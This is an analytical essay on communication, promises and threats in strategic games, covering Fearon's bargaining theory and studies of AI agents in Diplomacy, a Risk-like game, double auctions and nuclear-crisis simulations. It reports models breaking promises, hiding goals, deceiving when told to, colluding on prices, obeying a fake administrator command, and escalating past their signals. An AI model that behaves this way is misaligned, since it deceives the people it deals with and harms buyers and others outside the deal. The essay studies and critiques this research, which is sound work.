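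The rules of combat make allies valuable. All armies are equally strong and there are no dice, so if Susan attacks Nadia alone, the attack fails. If Roberto orders his army to support Susan's, the attack succeeds, two armies against one. But Susan must commit her army before she knows whether Roberto has supported her, done nothing or attacked the territory she is leaving.

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an agent that played Diplomacy with people in ordinary English. A planning program chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages based on the moves it intended. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*).

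Researchers disagree about whether Cicero was honest. Its developers left deceptive messages out of the training data and wanted it to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* (2023) argues that they failed. It describes a commitment that Cicero never intended to keep, an attack on Russia that broke an agreement, and a message in which Cicero claimed to have a girlfriend. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive, but on the grounds that it withheld messages that would have revealed hostile plans. The paper judges a system by what it leads others to believe, whatever its developers intended.

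These examples show different kinds of behaviour. The claim about a girlfriend was false. Breaking the agreement with Russia could have been either a planned betrayal or a change of mind. Hiding an attack meant withholding information, and experienced players know that nobody will warn them of an attack.

Examples also can't show how often Cicero deceived people. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that at least one opponent was a computer. Cicero won 20. People suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But software that compared the moves players had agreed to with their orders flagged a broken commitment in only 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to one another.

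Cicero seems to have broken its word less often than people did, although they trusted it less. The evidence is weak because about half of the betrayals the software flagged were false alarms. The software also missed betrayals of agreements that named no particular move, such as a general alliance.

People also labelled their own lies. They lied in about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and about 2.0% of their messages to other people, a ratio of less than three to one. The paper reports 3.7% and 0.6%, a ratio of about six to one, but those figures are shares of all the messages people sent, most of which went to Cicero.

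Cicero's success doesn't seem to have depended much on the content of its messages. Researchers ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Copies that discussed their moves finished with only 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games, and the margin of error includes zero. Playing as France instead of Russia made a difference of 2.8 centres. The small effect of messages may be due more to Cicero than to Diplomacy, because Cicero was hard to persuade. When one copy suggested a move to another, it changed the other's plan only 7% of the time, while people changed one another's plans 21% of the time.

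### General-purpose models at the same table

Cicero needed special training, but newer language models can play Diplomacy without it. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had various models play France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Players could write privately or to everyone. For four of the models, the researchers used GPT-4o to pick out France's promises in eight games each and check them against its next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest promises (35.2%) and Kimi-K2 the most (51.2%). The table gives the share of each kind of promise that the models broke:

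| Model | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

These rates aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, including those that promised nothing.

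Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would limit them most, and broke those. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to keep. A model can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a specific, valid order at the right moment. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of the "betrayals" were probably mistakes. Gemini and Kimi differ most clearly in the first two columns, where mistakes are a less likely explanation.

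The judge could be wrong too. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time, but all three were GPT-4o with different settings, so they could have made the same errors.

Comparing the same models with and without messages shows the effect of talk more clearly. Some communication remains even without messages, though, because players can still read intentions from moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a silent game in which an earlier Meta agent entered another player's home territory early on, which players would often see as an act of war.

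In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), six older models played a four-player version of Diplomacy. They finished with these numbers of supply centres:

| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 |

OpenAI's o1 lost the most ground when players could talk, even though its orders succeeded more often. Its success rate for attacks, for example, rose from 44% to 83%. Perhaps the weaker players used the conversations to unite against the leader. The results could also be due to chance, since the paper gives a single figure for each condition and no measure of spread.

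Duffy and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models. Their score combined survival, supply centres and speed of victory. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them, a lead that could be due to chance. Other players were generally friendlier to o3 than to Kimi, and the researchers suspect that o3 held back from attacking friendly players. But the smaller lead could equally mean that messages helped Kimi. The researchers also didn't test whether the difference between the two leads could be due to chance.

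Another of their experiments tested whether a player facing a hostile alliance could talk its way out. Mistral-Small played all the other powers, which regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Lies worked 11% of the time, and appeals to reason or fairness hardly worked. A fake command from an administrator, telling the recipient to obey Turkey, worked 31% of the time. Like the prompt injections in the bargaining tournament, this result is little evidence of how persuasive honest diplomacy could be.

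### Private alliances in a simpler war game

In Diplomacy, tactical skill matters so much that it can hide the effect of negotiation. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to conquer two secretly assigned regions wins. On its turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages. It can also give troops to an opponent, so allies can offer material help as well as promises. Six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI played the game, and in some games a person took one of the four places.

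In one game with private channels, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied itself with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted more troops from Blue and finally attacked it to win. Yellow could hardly have done this if all its messages had been public, because Blue and Green would have seen it seeking alliances with both of them.

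Agents normally won 22.2% of their games. When the researchers barred one agent from negotiating while the other three could still talk, it won only 12.3%. This compares the same agents with and without messages, but it measures the disadvantage of being the only one left out. Each game has at most one winner, so letting all four negotiate can change who wins but can't raise the average win rate above 25%.

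On average, the models kept 70.2% of their agreements and people kept 65.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, kept 77.7%. But judging by its written reasoning, it also sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the average model. An agent can keep more of its promises than others and still mislead people more often, for example by hiding its objective.

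People made simpler deals than the models and were much less generous. They promised troops 0.06 times per deal, compared with 0.38 for the average model. People won 41.5% of their games, while the average model won 22.0% from the same starting positions and Gemini won 44.6%. This suggested that the models were too accommodating, so the researchers told some agents to bargain harder, some to ask for more troops and others to deceive when necessary.

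| Instruction to the agent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| Bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Seek more troops from others | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |
| Deal with only one partner | 16.7% |
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3% |

The instruction to deceive raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21.1% to 83.0%, but the share of agreements kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. Most of the added deception therefore didn't involve breaking an agreement. The gains in win rate are uncertain because each row covers only 162 starting positions, and none of the five comparisons with the first row would pass a strict correction for multiple tests. The gains also came against opponents without the new instructions. If all four agents had received those instructions, they couldn't all have won more often.

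All the talk in this game was private and between two players. Adding a public channel would show whether a player like Yellow can still keep two allies apart when those allies can share information in front of everyone.

### When sellers can talk to one another

In a market, the people outside a conversation may be customers. Suppose two sellers each have one bicycle that cost them $80. One buyer would pay up to $100 and the other up to $90. If the sellers compete, they might both sell at $85. If they agree to ask for $95, only the first buyer can afford a bicycle:

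| | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' total gain | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sales at $85 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| One sale at $95 | $15 | $5 | $20 |

The agreement gives the sellers $5 more between them and costs the buyers $15. The sellers also face a social dilemma, because either could secretly ask for $94 and be sure of making the only sale. Messages that help them trust each other solve this dilemma but make the market worse overall. If an experiment measured only how well the sellers cooperated, the messages would look like a success.

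*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested whether language models would collude in a market where they played both the sellers and the buyers. In each round, the models could plan and send messages before naming their prices, and they could save one note for later rounds. Whenever a buyer's bid reached a seller's asking price, the two traded at the midpoint between those prices. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could communicate in natural language.

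Earlier studies of collusion between pricing algorithms had simplified the buyers or left them out. In this experiment, the buyers were models too and could respond to the sellers by lowering their bids. But they could only refuse to buy, not veto a price agreement as a committee member can veto a division under the unanimity rule. Using different models as sellers isn't a reliable safeguard either, since mixed groups weren't always less prone to collusion than groups of identical models.

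## Threats, reassurance and escalation

Two states close to war have good reason to talk, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Yet wars break out between leaders who would both have preferred a settlement. The political scientist James Fearon showed how this can happen between rational leaders, and the weakness of cheap talk is part of his explanation.

### Why rivals can't simply tell each other

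Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives an example of two states with $100 to divide. War costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives both states more than $30 is better for both than war.

The trouble is that neither may know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose Susan and Roberto lead the two states. Roberto can seize part of the $100, and Susan must then accept what is left or go to war. War still costs him $20. It costs her either $10 or $40, and only she knows which:

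| Susan's cost of war | What war is worth to her | Most Roberto can take without a war |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $40 | $60 |
| $40 | $10 | $90 |

Roberto thinks there is a 60% chance that her cost is $40. He could safely take $60. If he takes $90, he has a 60% chance of keeping it and a 40% chance of a war worth $30 to him, for an average of $66. That is more than $60, so he takes $90 and risks war.

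Now suppose Susan speaks first. If Roberto took only $60 whenever she said "War would cost us just $10", she would say it even when her cost was $40, because that would raise her share from $10 to $40. Roberto therefore learns nothing from her statement, so he still takes $90, and the risk of war is still 40%. Fearon proves more generally that if an announcement costs nothing and Roberto doesn't choose among demands at random, he makes the same demand whatever Susan says.

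Credible communication is harder here than in the Crawford–Sobel model, where rough reports can be believable because a sender in a low state wants a lower action than a sender in a high state. Susan wants Roberto to take as little as possible, whatever her cost of war.

Fearon sees the same problem in July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia would want to sound firm in any case. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do because he didn't want to reveal how strongly Germany backed Austria.

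States sometimes gain by hiding their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But a state that reveals such an advantage to win a better deal may weaken that advantage.

### What an audience adds

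A threat is more informative if a bluffer would rather not make it. States can make their threats more informative by mobilising troops or signing alliances, and leaders can sometimes do so just by speaking in public. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, analysed crises in which a leader who backs down in public suffers audience costs at home.

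Suppose Susan threatens to fight if Roberto crosses a border, and he crosses it anyway. Giving way is worth 0 to her if she threatened him privately. If she threatened him publicly, voters punish her for giving way, and it is worth −0.5. Her choice then depends on how she values fighting:

| Value of fighting to Susan | After a private threat | After a public threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Fights | Fights |
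| −0.3 | Gives way, for 0 | Fights, because −0.3 is better than −0.5 |
| −0.7 | Gives way, for 0 | Gives way, for −0.5 |

If fighting is worth −0.3 to Susan, a public threat makes her fight when she otherwise would not have. If it is worth −0.7, she loses 0.5 whenever Roberto calls her bluff, so she may prefer not to threaten him publicly. For both reasons, Roberto should take a public threat more seriously than a private one. But he may cross the border anyway, and if Susan values fighting at −0.3, she then ends up in a war she could have avoided by keeping quiet.

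In Fearon's model, the audience costs of backing down grow as the confrontation goes on. Suppose Susan and Roberto both value fighting at −0.3, and these costs rise by 0.1 a day for her and 0.2 a day for him. On day 2, backing down would give Roberto −0.4, so he would rather fight. It would give Susan only −0.2, so if she sees that he is now committed, she does better to back down. If both hold out until day 4, both would rather fight. The example illustrates Fearon's conclusion that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. He also concludes that publicly known military strength has no direct effect on which side backs down once the crisis has begun, presumably because both sides took it into account when they decided to enter the crisis.

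Such a threat is still cheap talk if voters choose whether to punish Susan, but not if the rules automatically deduct the 0.5. Either way, the game needs a way to impose the loss.

Political scientists still disagree about how much audience costs matter in real crises. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes two debates, one about whether audience costs exist and the other about how researchers could tell. The evidence is hard to interpret because a leader who expects voters to punish her for backing down will avoid threats she can't carry out, so voters never get a chance to punish her. Voters may also care more about the outcome than about whether she kept her word.

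Some theorists think threats can be informative even without voters. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) argues that a threat, public or private, can damage the whole relationship between two states. A state that doesn't care much about the issue has little reason to risk that damage, so a threat signals resolve. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites Ann Sartori's argument that states want to keep a reputation that makes their threats believable in later disputes. Both mechanisms need a relationship that continues after the threat, and Susan and Roberto don't have one because they divide the $100 only once.

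### Why a private threat may work better

Roberto may have voters too, and they may punish him for giving in to Susan. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) adds this second audience to the theory and finds that a private threat, though less credible, can be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

Suppose Roberto has crossed the border. If he stays, he gets 1 if Susan gives way and −0.5 if she fights. If he withdraws after Susan threatens him privately, he gets 0, because nobody else knows that she forced him out. If he thinks there is a 70% chance that she means it, staying is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05, so he withdraws.

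Now suppose she makes the threat publicly and Roberto is certain that she means it. Staying is worth −0.5 to him. If his voters would punish him by 0.6 for yielding to a public threat, withdrawing is worth −0.6, so he stays and they fight. If the punishment were only 0.4, he would withdraw. With these numbers, a public threat is worse than a private one only when yielding in public would hurt Roberto more than war.

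Kurizaki uses the dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada as his historical example. Katagiri and Min, who study diplomatic signals using computational methods, warn that talks between heads of state are unlikely to stay private, which encourages posturing. They therefore argue that lower-level officials should first work out the issues in private.

### Cheap threats in the laboratory

*Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) tested threats that had no audience. A defender met eight possible challengers one after another. Each challenger decided whether to enter, and the defender decided whether to fight. The defender had a one-in-three chance of being strong, in which case it did better by fighting. A weak defender did better in any single encounter by giving way. Challengers knew these odds and saw how the defender had treated earlier challengers.

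In theory, even a weak defender should fight the early challengers to scare off the later ones, and the early challengers should expect this and stay out. Messages shouldn't matter, because weak and strong defenders would make the same threats. The students played the whole sequence five times in silence. After that, the defender could privately tell each challenger whether it would fight, and almost every defender threatened to. The table shows how often challengers entered:

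| Situation | No threat | After a threat |
|---|---|---|
| First challenger | 83% | 38% |
| Second challenger, if the first stayed out | 100% | 52% |
| Second challenger, if the defender fought the first | 26% | 12% |
| Any later challenger, once the defender has backed down | 95% | 85% |

Threats stopped deterring challengers after the second period, unless the defender had already backed down. By then, challengers could often judge the defender by its actions.

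Weak defenders also fought the first challenger more often after threatening to, even though later challengers would not have known if they had broken their word. Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat may show the defender understands the game, or that people dislike being inconsistent.

The students always played in silence first, so practice could explain part of the change. In theory, defenders should fight early and challengers should stay out early, and students may have moved towards both just by playing more. Behaviour after a defender had backed down is better evidence that the words themselves mattered, because practice is less likely to explain it, though the effects were smaller. Backing down reveals that a defender is weak, so in theory it should give way from then on and challengers should always enter. But when defenders could send threats, those who had backed down fought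 17% of the time, compared with less than 3% when they couldn't, and challengers entered less often.

They also contrast with some evidence from real disputes. Tingley and Walter cite Sartori's study of military disputes between 1816 and 1993, in which diplomatic statements changed an opponent's mind only if the speaker had already invested in its credibility through the costly use of force.

### Peace before the first message arrives

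In Chupilkin's war game, the agents' main problem was reassuring each other. Each agent's best outcome is to attack alone, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and, worst of all, doing nothing while the other attacks. A promise not to attack is therefore as suspect as a promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, unless the agents care about keeping the game going.

The full study, from May 2026, has 320 games with four models. Each model played 20 games in each of four conditions. In one of them, the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, and all 80 games ended in war. The table gives the number of wars in the other three, worked out from the paper's percentages:

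| Model | Two players, silent | Two players, with messages | Three players, silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Gemini | 18 | 10 | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 | 6 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All, out of 80 | 52 (65%) | 34 (42.5%) | 65 (81.3%) |

There were 18 fewer wars in the games with messages than in those without, and Gemini and GPT-5 Mini account for 17 of them. GPT-5 attacked nearly every time with or without messages, and Sonnet stayed peaceful in both cases.

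The prompt may have encouraged this split between models, because it ranks the outcomes without specifying whether agents collect a payoff in every period or only when the game ends. GPT-5 reasoned that attacking would avoid the worst payoff, which makes sense if only one payoff counts, while Sonnet wrote about losing a stream of good outcomes, as if payoffs add up.

The drop came in the first period, before either agent could read a message. After that, there was little conflict left for messages to prevent. Of the games that got past the first period, 28 of 29 stayed peaceful without messages and 46 of 47 did with them.

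Some messages that Chupilkin quotes arrived too late to affect play in the first period. GPT-5 Mini usually wrote that it would do nothing that period and asked whether the other agent would do the same, but the other agent received the message only after it had acted. The paper also describes a GPT-5 agent as responding to a cooperative proposal by announcing an attack, but that agent had almost certainly not seen the proposal.

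The paper prints only the prompt for the silent two-player game, so it is hard to tell whether agents held back because they expected to talk later or because the prompt hinted at cooperation. Delivering the first messages before the first actions would show whether the content of the messages matters. Telling agents about a log that never delivers anything would show how much mentioning a channel affects their behavior.

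With messages, wars in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided wars rose slightly, from 25 to 27. Chupilkin infers that communication is especially good at preventing mutual first strikes. But much of the shift would be expected simply because agents attacked less often. If two agents each attack independently with probability 0.8, both attack 64% of the time and only one does 32% of the time. At a probability of 0.4, those figures are 16% and 48%. If each agent had decided independently, with the same chance of attacking as its copy, the war rates in the table would imply about 26 two-sided wars in silence and 12 with messages. The gap between 12 and the actual 7 could be due to chance.

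The agents' messages contained some inventive diplomacy. Chupilkin classes 29.2% of GPT-5's messages as proposals for rules, such as requiring agents to announce an attack one round in advance. But only two of GPT-5's games with messages stayed peaceful. Agents get 20 chances to write a message in a peaceful game and two if war starts in the first period, so the two peaceful games supplied about half of GPT-5's messages and perhaps most of its proposals.

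Chupilkin did not test messages with three players, where war was more common. A three-player test could also have compared public and private reassurance, and shown whether two agents would use private messages to plan an attack on the third.

### Signals in a nuclear crisis

Payne cites two earlier studies of language models in war games. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's own simulation, published in February 2026, runs for many turns so that the leaders can develop reputations.

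GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assesses the crisis, predicts its rival's move, declares a signal and chooses an action, which need not match. There are 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scores them from −95 to 1,000, but the models see only verbal descriptions. He counts a signal and an action as a match if they are within 50 points of each other:

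| Model | Matched its signal | Went further | Held back | Opponents' ratings of "highly credible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% |

The ratings in the last column, of whether recent signals matched actions, closely follow the match rates, so opponents evidently noticed who kept their word, at least on average. Their prompts made this easy by listing the rival's last five signals and actions and marking whether they matched.

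Claude's reliability seemed to depend on the stakes:

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Went further | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 70% | 3% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Payne thinks Claude deliberately built trust at low stakes and exploited it once the crisis turned nuclear. But some of this pattern comes from the scoring. Conventional actions are mostly 10 points apart, so a model could announce military exercises (40 points), launch a full-scale assault (80) and still count as keeping its word. Nuclear actions are mostly at least 75 points apart, so going one step further than announced usually counts as a mismatch. The turns are also grouped by the action taken, which puts many of those in which Claude exceeded a modest signal into the higher groups. Grouping them by the signal would show more directly whether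 rivals could trust what Claude signaled.

The program sometimes accidentally replaces a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the affected model is told that this was unintended. In Payne's best-known example, GPT-5.2 builds a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then strikes. On its last turn, GPT-5.2 signalled and chose 725, a limited nuclear campaign, but an accident raised the action to 1,000, all-out nuclear war. Payne lists this turn as a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000.

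Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its rival that an accident was unintended. Models could have said so without giving anything up, and the prompts had encouraged them to consider it. By Fearon's logic, the message might not have helped, because a model that escalated on purpose could have sent it too. But the silence left rivals to treat every accident as deliberate aggression.

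It is also unclear when rivals read the signals. According to one appendix, signals are the only communication available within a turn, but according to another, they become visible only in the next turn. If the second is right, a model learns what its rival announced and what it did at the same time. An announcement of restraint then can't lull anyone during the turn it refers to, and can only affect later turns by making the rival look more or less reliable.

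### Believed, but not feared

A reputation for keeping its word didn't always help a model. Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve as highly credible more often than any other model's, but in games without a deadline it lost all four times it faced another model. Payne argues that opponents trusted it to show restraint and so felt safe to escalate. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated much further as the deadline approached. It won six of those eight games, and its ratings for resolve rose from 43% to 67%.

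Payne also argues that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. His evidence is that two copies of Claude, which trusted each other's signals, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other, and their game ran for the full 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini, which didn't trust each other, reached nuclear use on the first turn. Each pair played only one game, so differences between the models explain these results at least as well as credibility does.

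Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. After the other 73%, opponents either escalated or carried on as before. The paper doesn't report how many did each, so its detailed results don't quite support the abstract's claim that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance.

A threat can work even if the opponent carries on as before. If Susan says "If you use nuclear weapons, I will retaliate" and Roberto continues with conventional attacks, she has deterred him from doing what she warned against, but the study counts this as a failure. The study also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after turns without a threat. A rate of 10% would mean that the threats helped, while 40% would mean that they backfired. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats, so the overall result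 mostly reflects how opponents responded to one model.

Actual nuclear use didn't intimidate opponents much either. One part of the paper says they de-escalated after only 4 of 28 uses (14%), while another part gives 18%. The rules may explain this better than the models' psychology. Each turn, the side with the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. Backing down therefore loses territory unless the other side backs down too. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one.

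All 21 games included signals, so the study can't show whether signalling made the crises more or less violent. Testing that would require games with the same scenarios and no signals. It would also require more games, because the scenarios and deadlines seem to have had large effects of their own. For example, GPT-5.2's escalation typically peaked at 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) in games without a deadline and at 900 in games with one.

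### An audience that can't punish

The models in Payne's games often reasoned as if the world were watching. In one game, Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Its instructions had encouraged this reasoning. In one scenario, three allies are watching and will reconsider their commitments if the leader looks weak. In another, backing down will bring challenges from around the world.

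But those allies and rivals exist only in the text. The game has two players, and no rule penalizes a leader for retreating after a threat. The leader may lose territory, but it would have lost just as much without the threat. Its rival may also stop believing it, which can hurt it later, but that harm comes from its reputation with an opponent rather than from a penalty imposed by an audience.

A model could still behave as if it faced audience costs, either because it takes the story seriously or because it has learned from human writing that leaders lose face when they back down. The students in Tingley and Walter's experiment sometimes carried out private threats when it wasn't in their interest. But the warnings in Payne's scenarios against backing down or looking weak apply whether or not the leader has threatened anyone, so they give a model that believes them a reason to be firmer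 in general, but no added reason to honour a threat. Fearon's theory, by contrast, depends on the extra loss from retreating after a public confrontation.

Researchers could give a simulated leader a real audience by adding a third agent, an ally that decides each turn how much support to send. They could then compare crises in which the leader threatens its rival publicly, threatens it privately or says nothing. The leader would face an audience cost if the ally cut its support more after a broken public threat than after the same retreat without a public threat. If the leader also became less willing to retreat after threatening publicly, it would be responding to that cost as Fearon's theory predicts. Researchers could also test Kurizaki's argument by giving the rival its own ally and checking whether the rival yields more readily when that ally can't see the threat.
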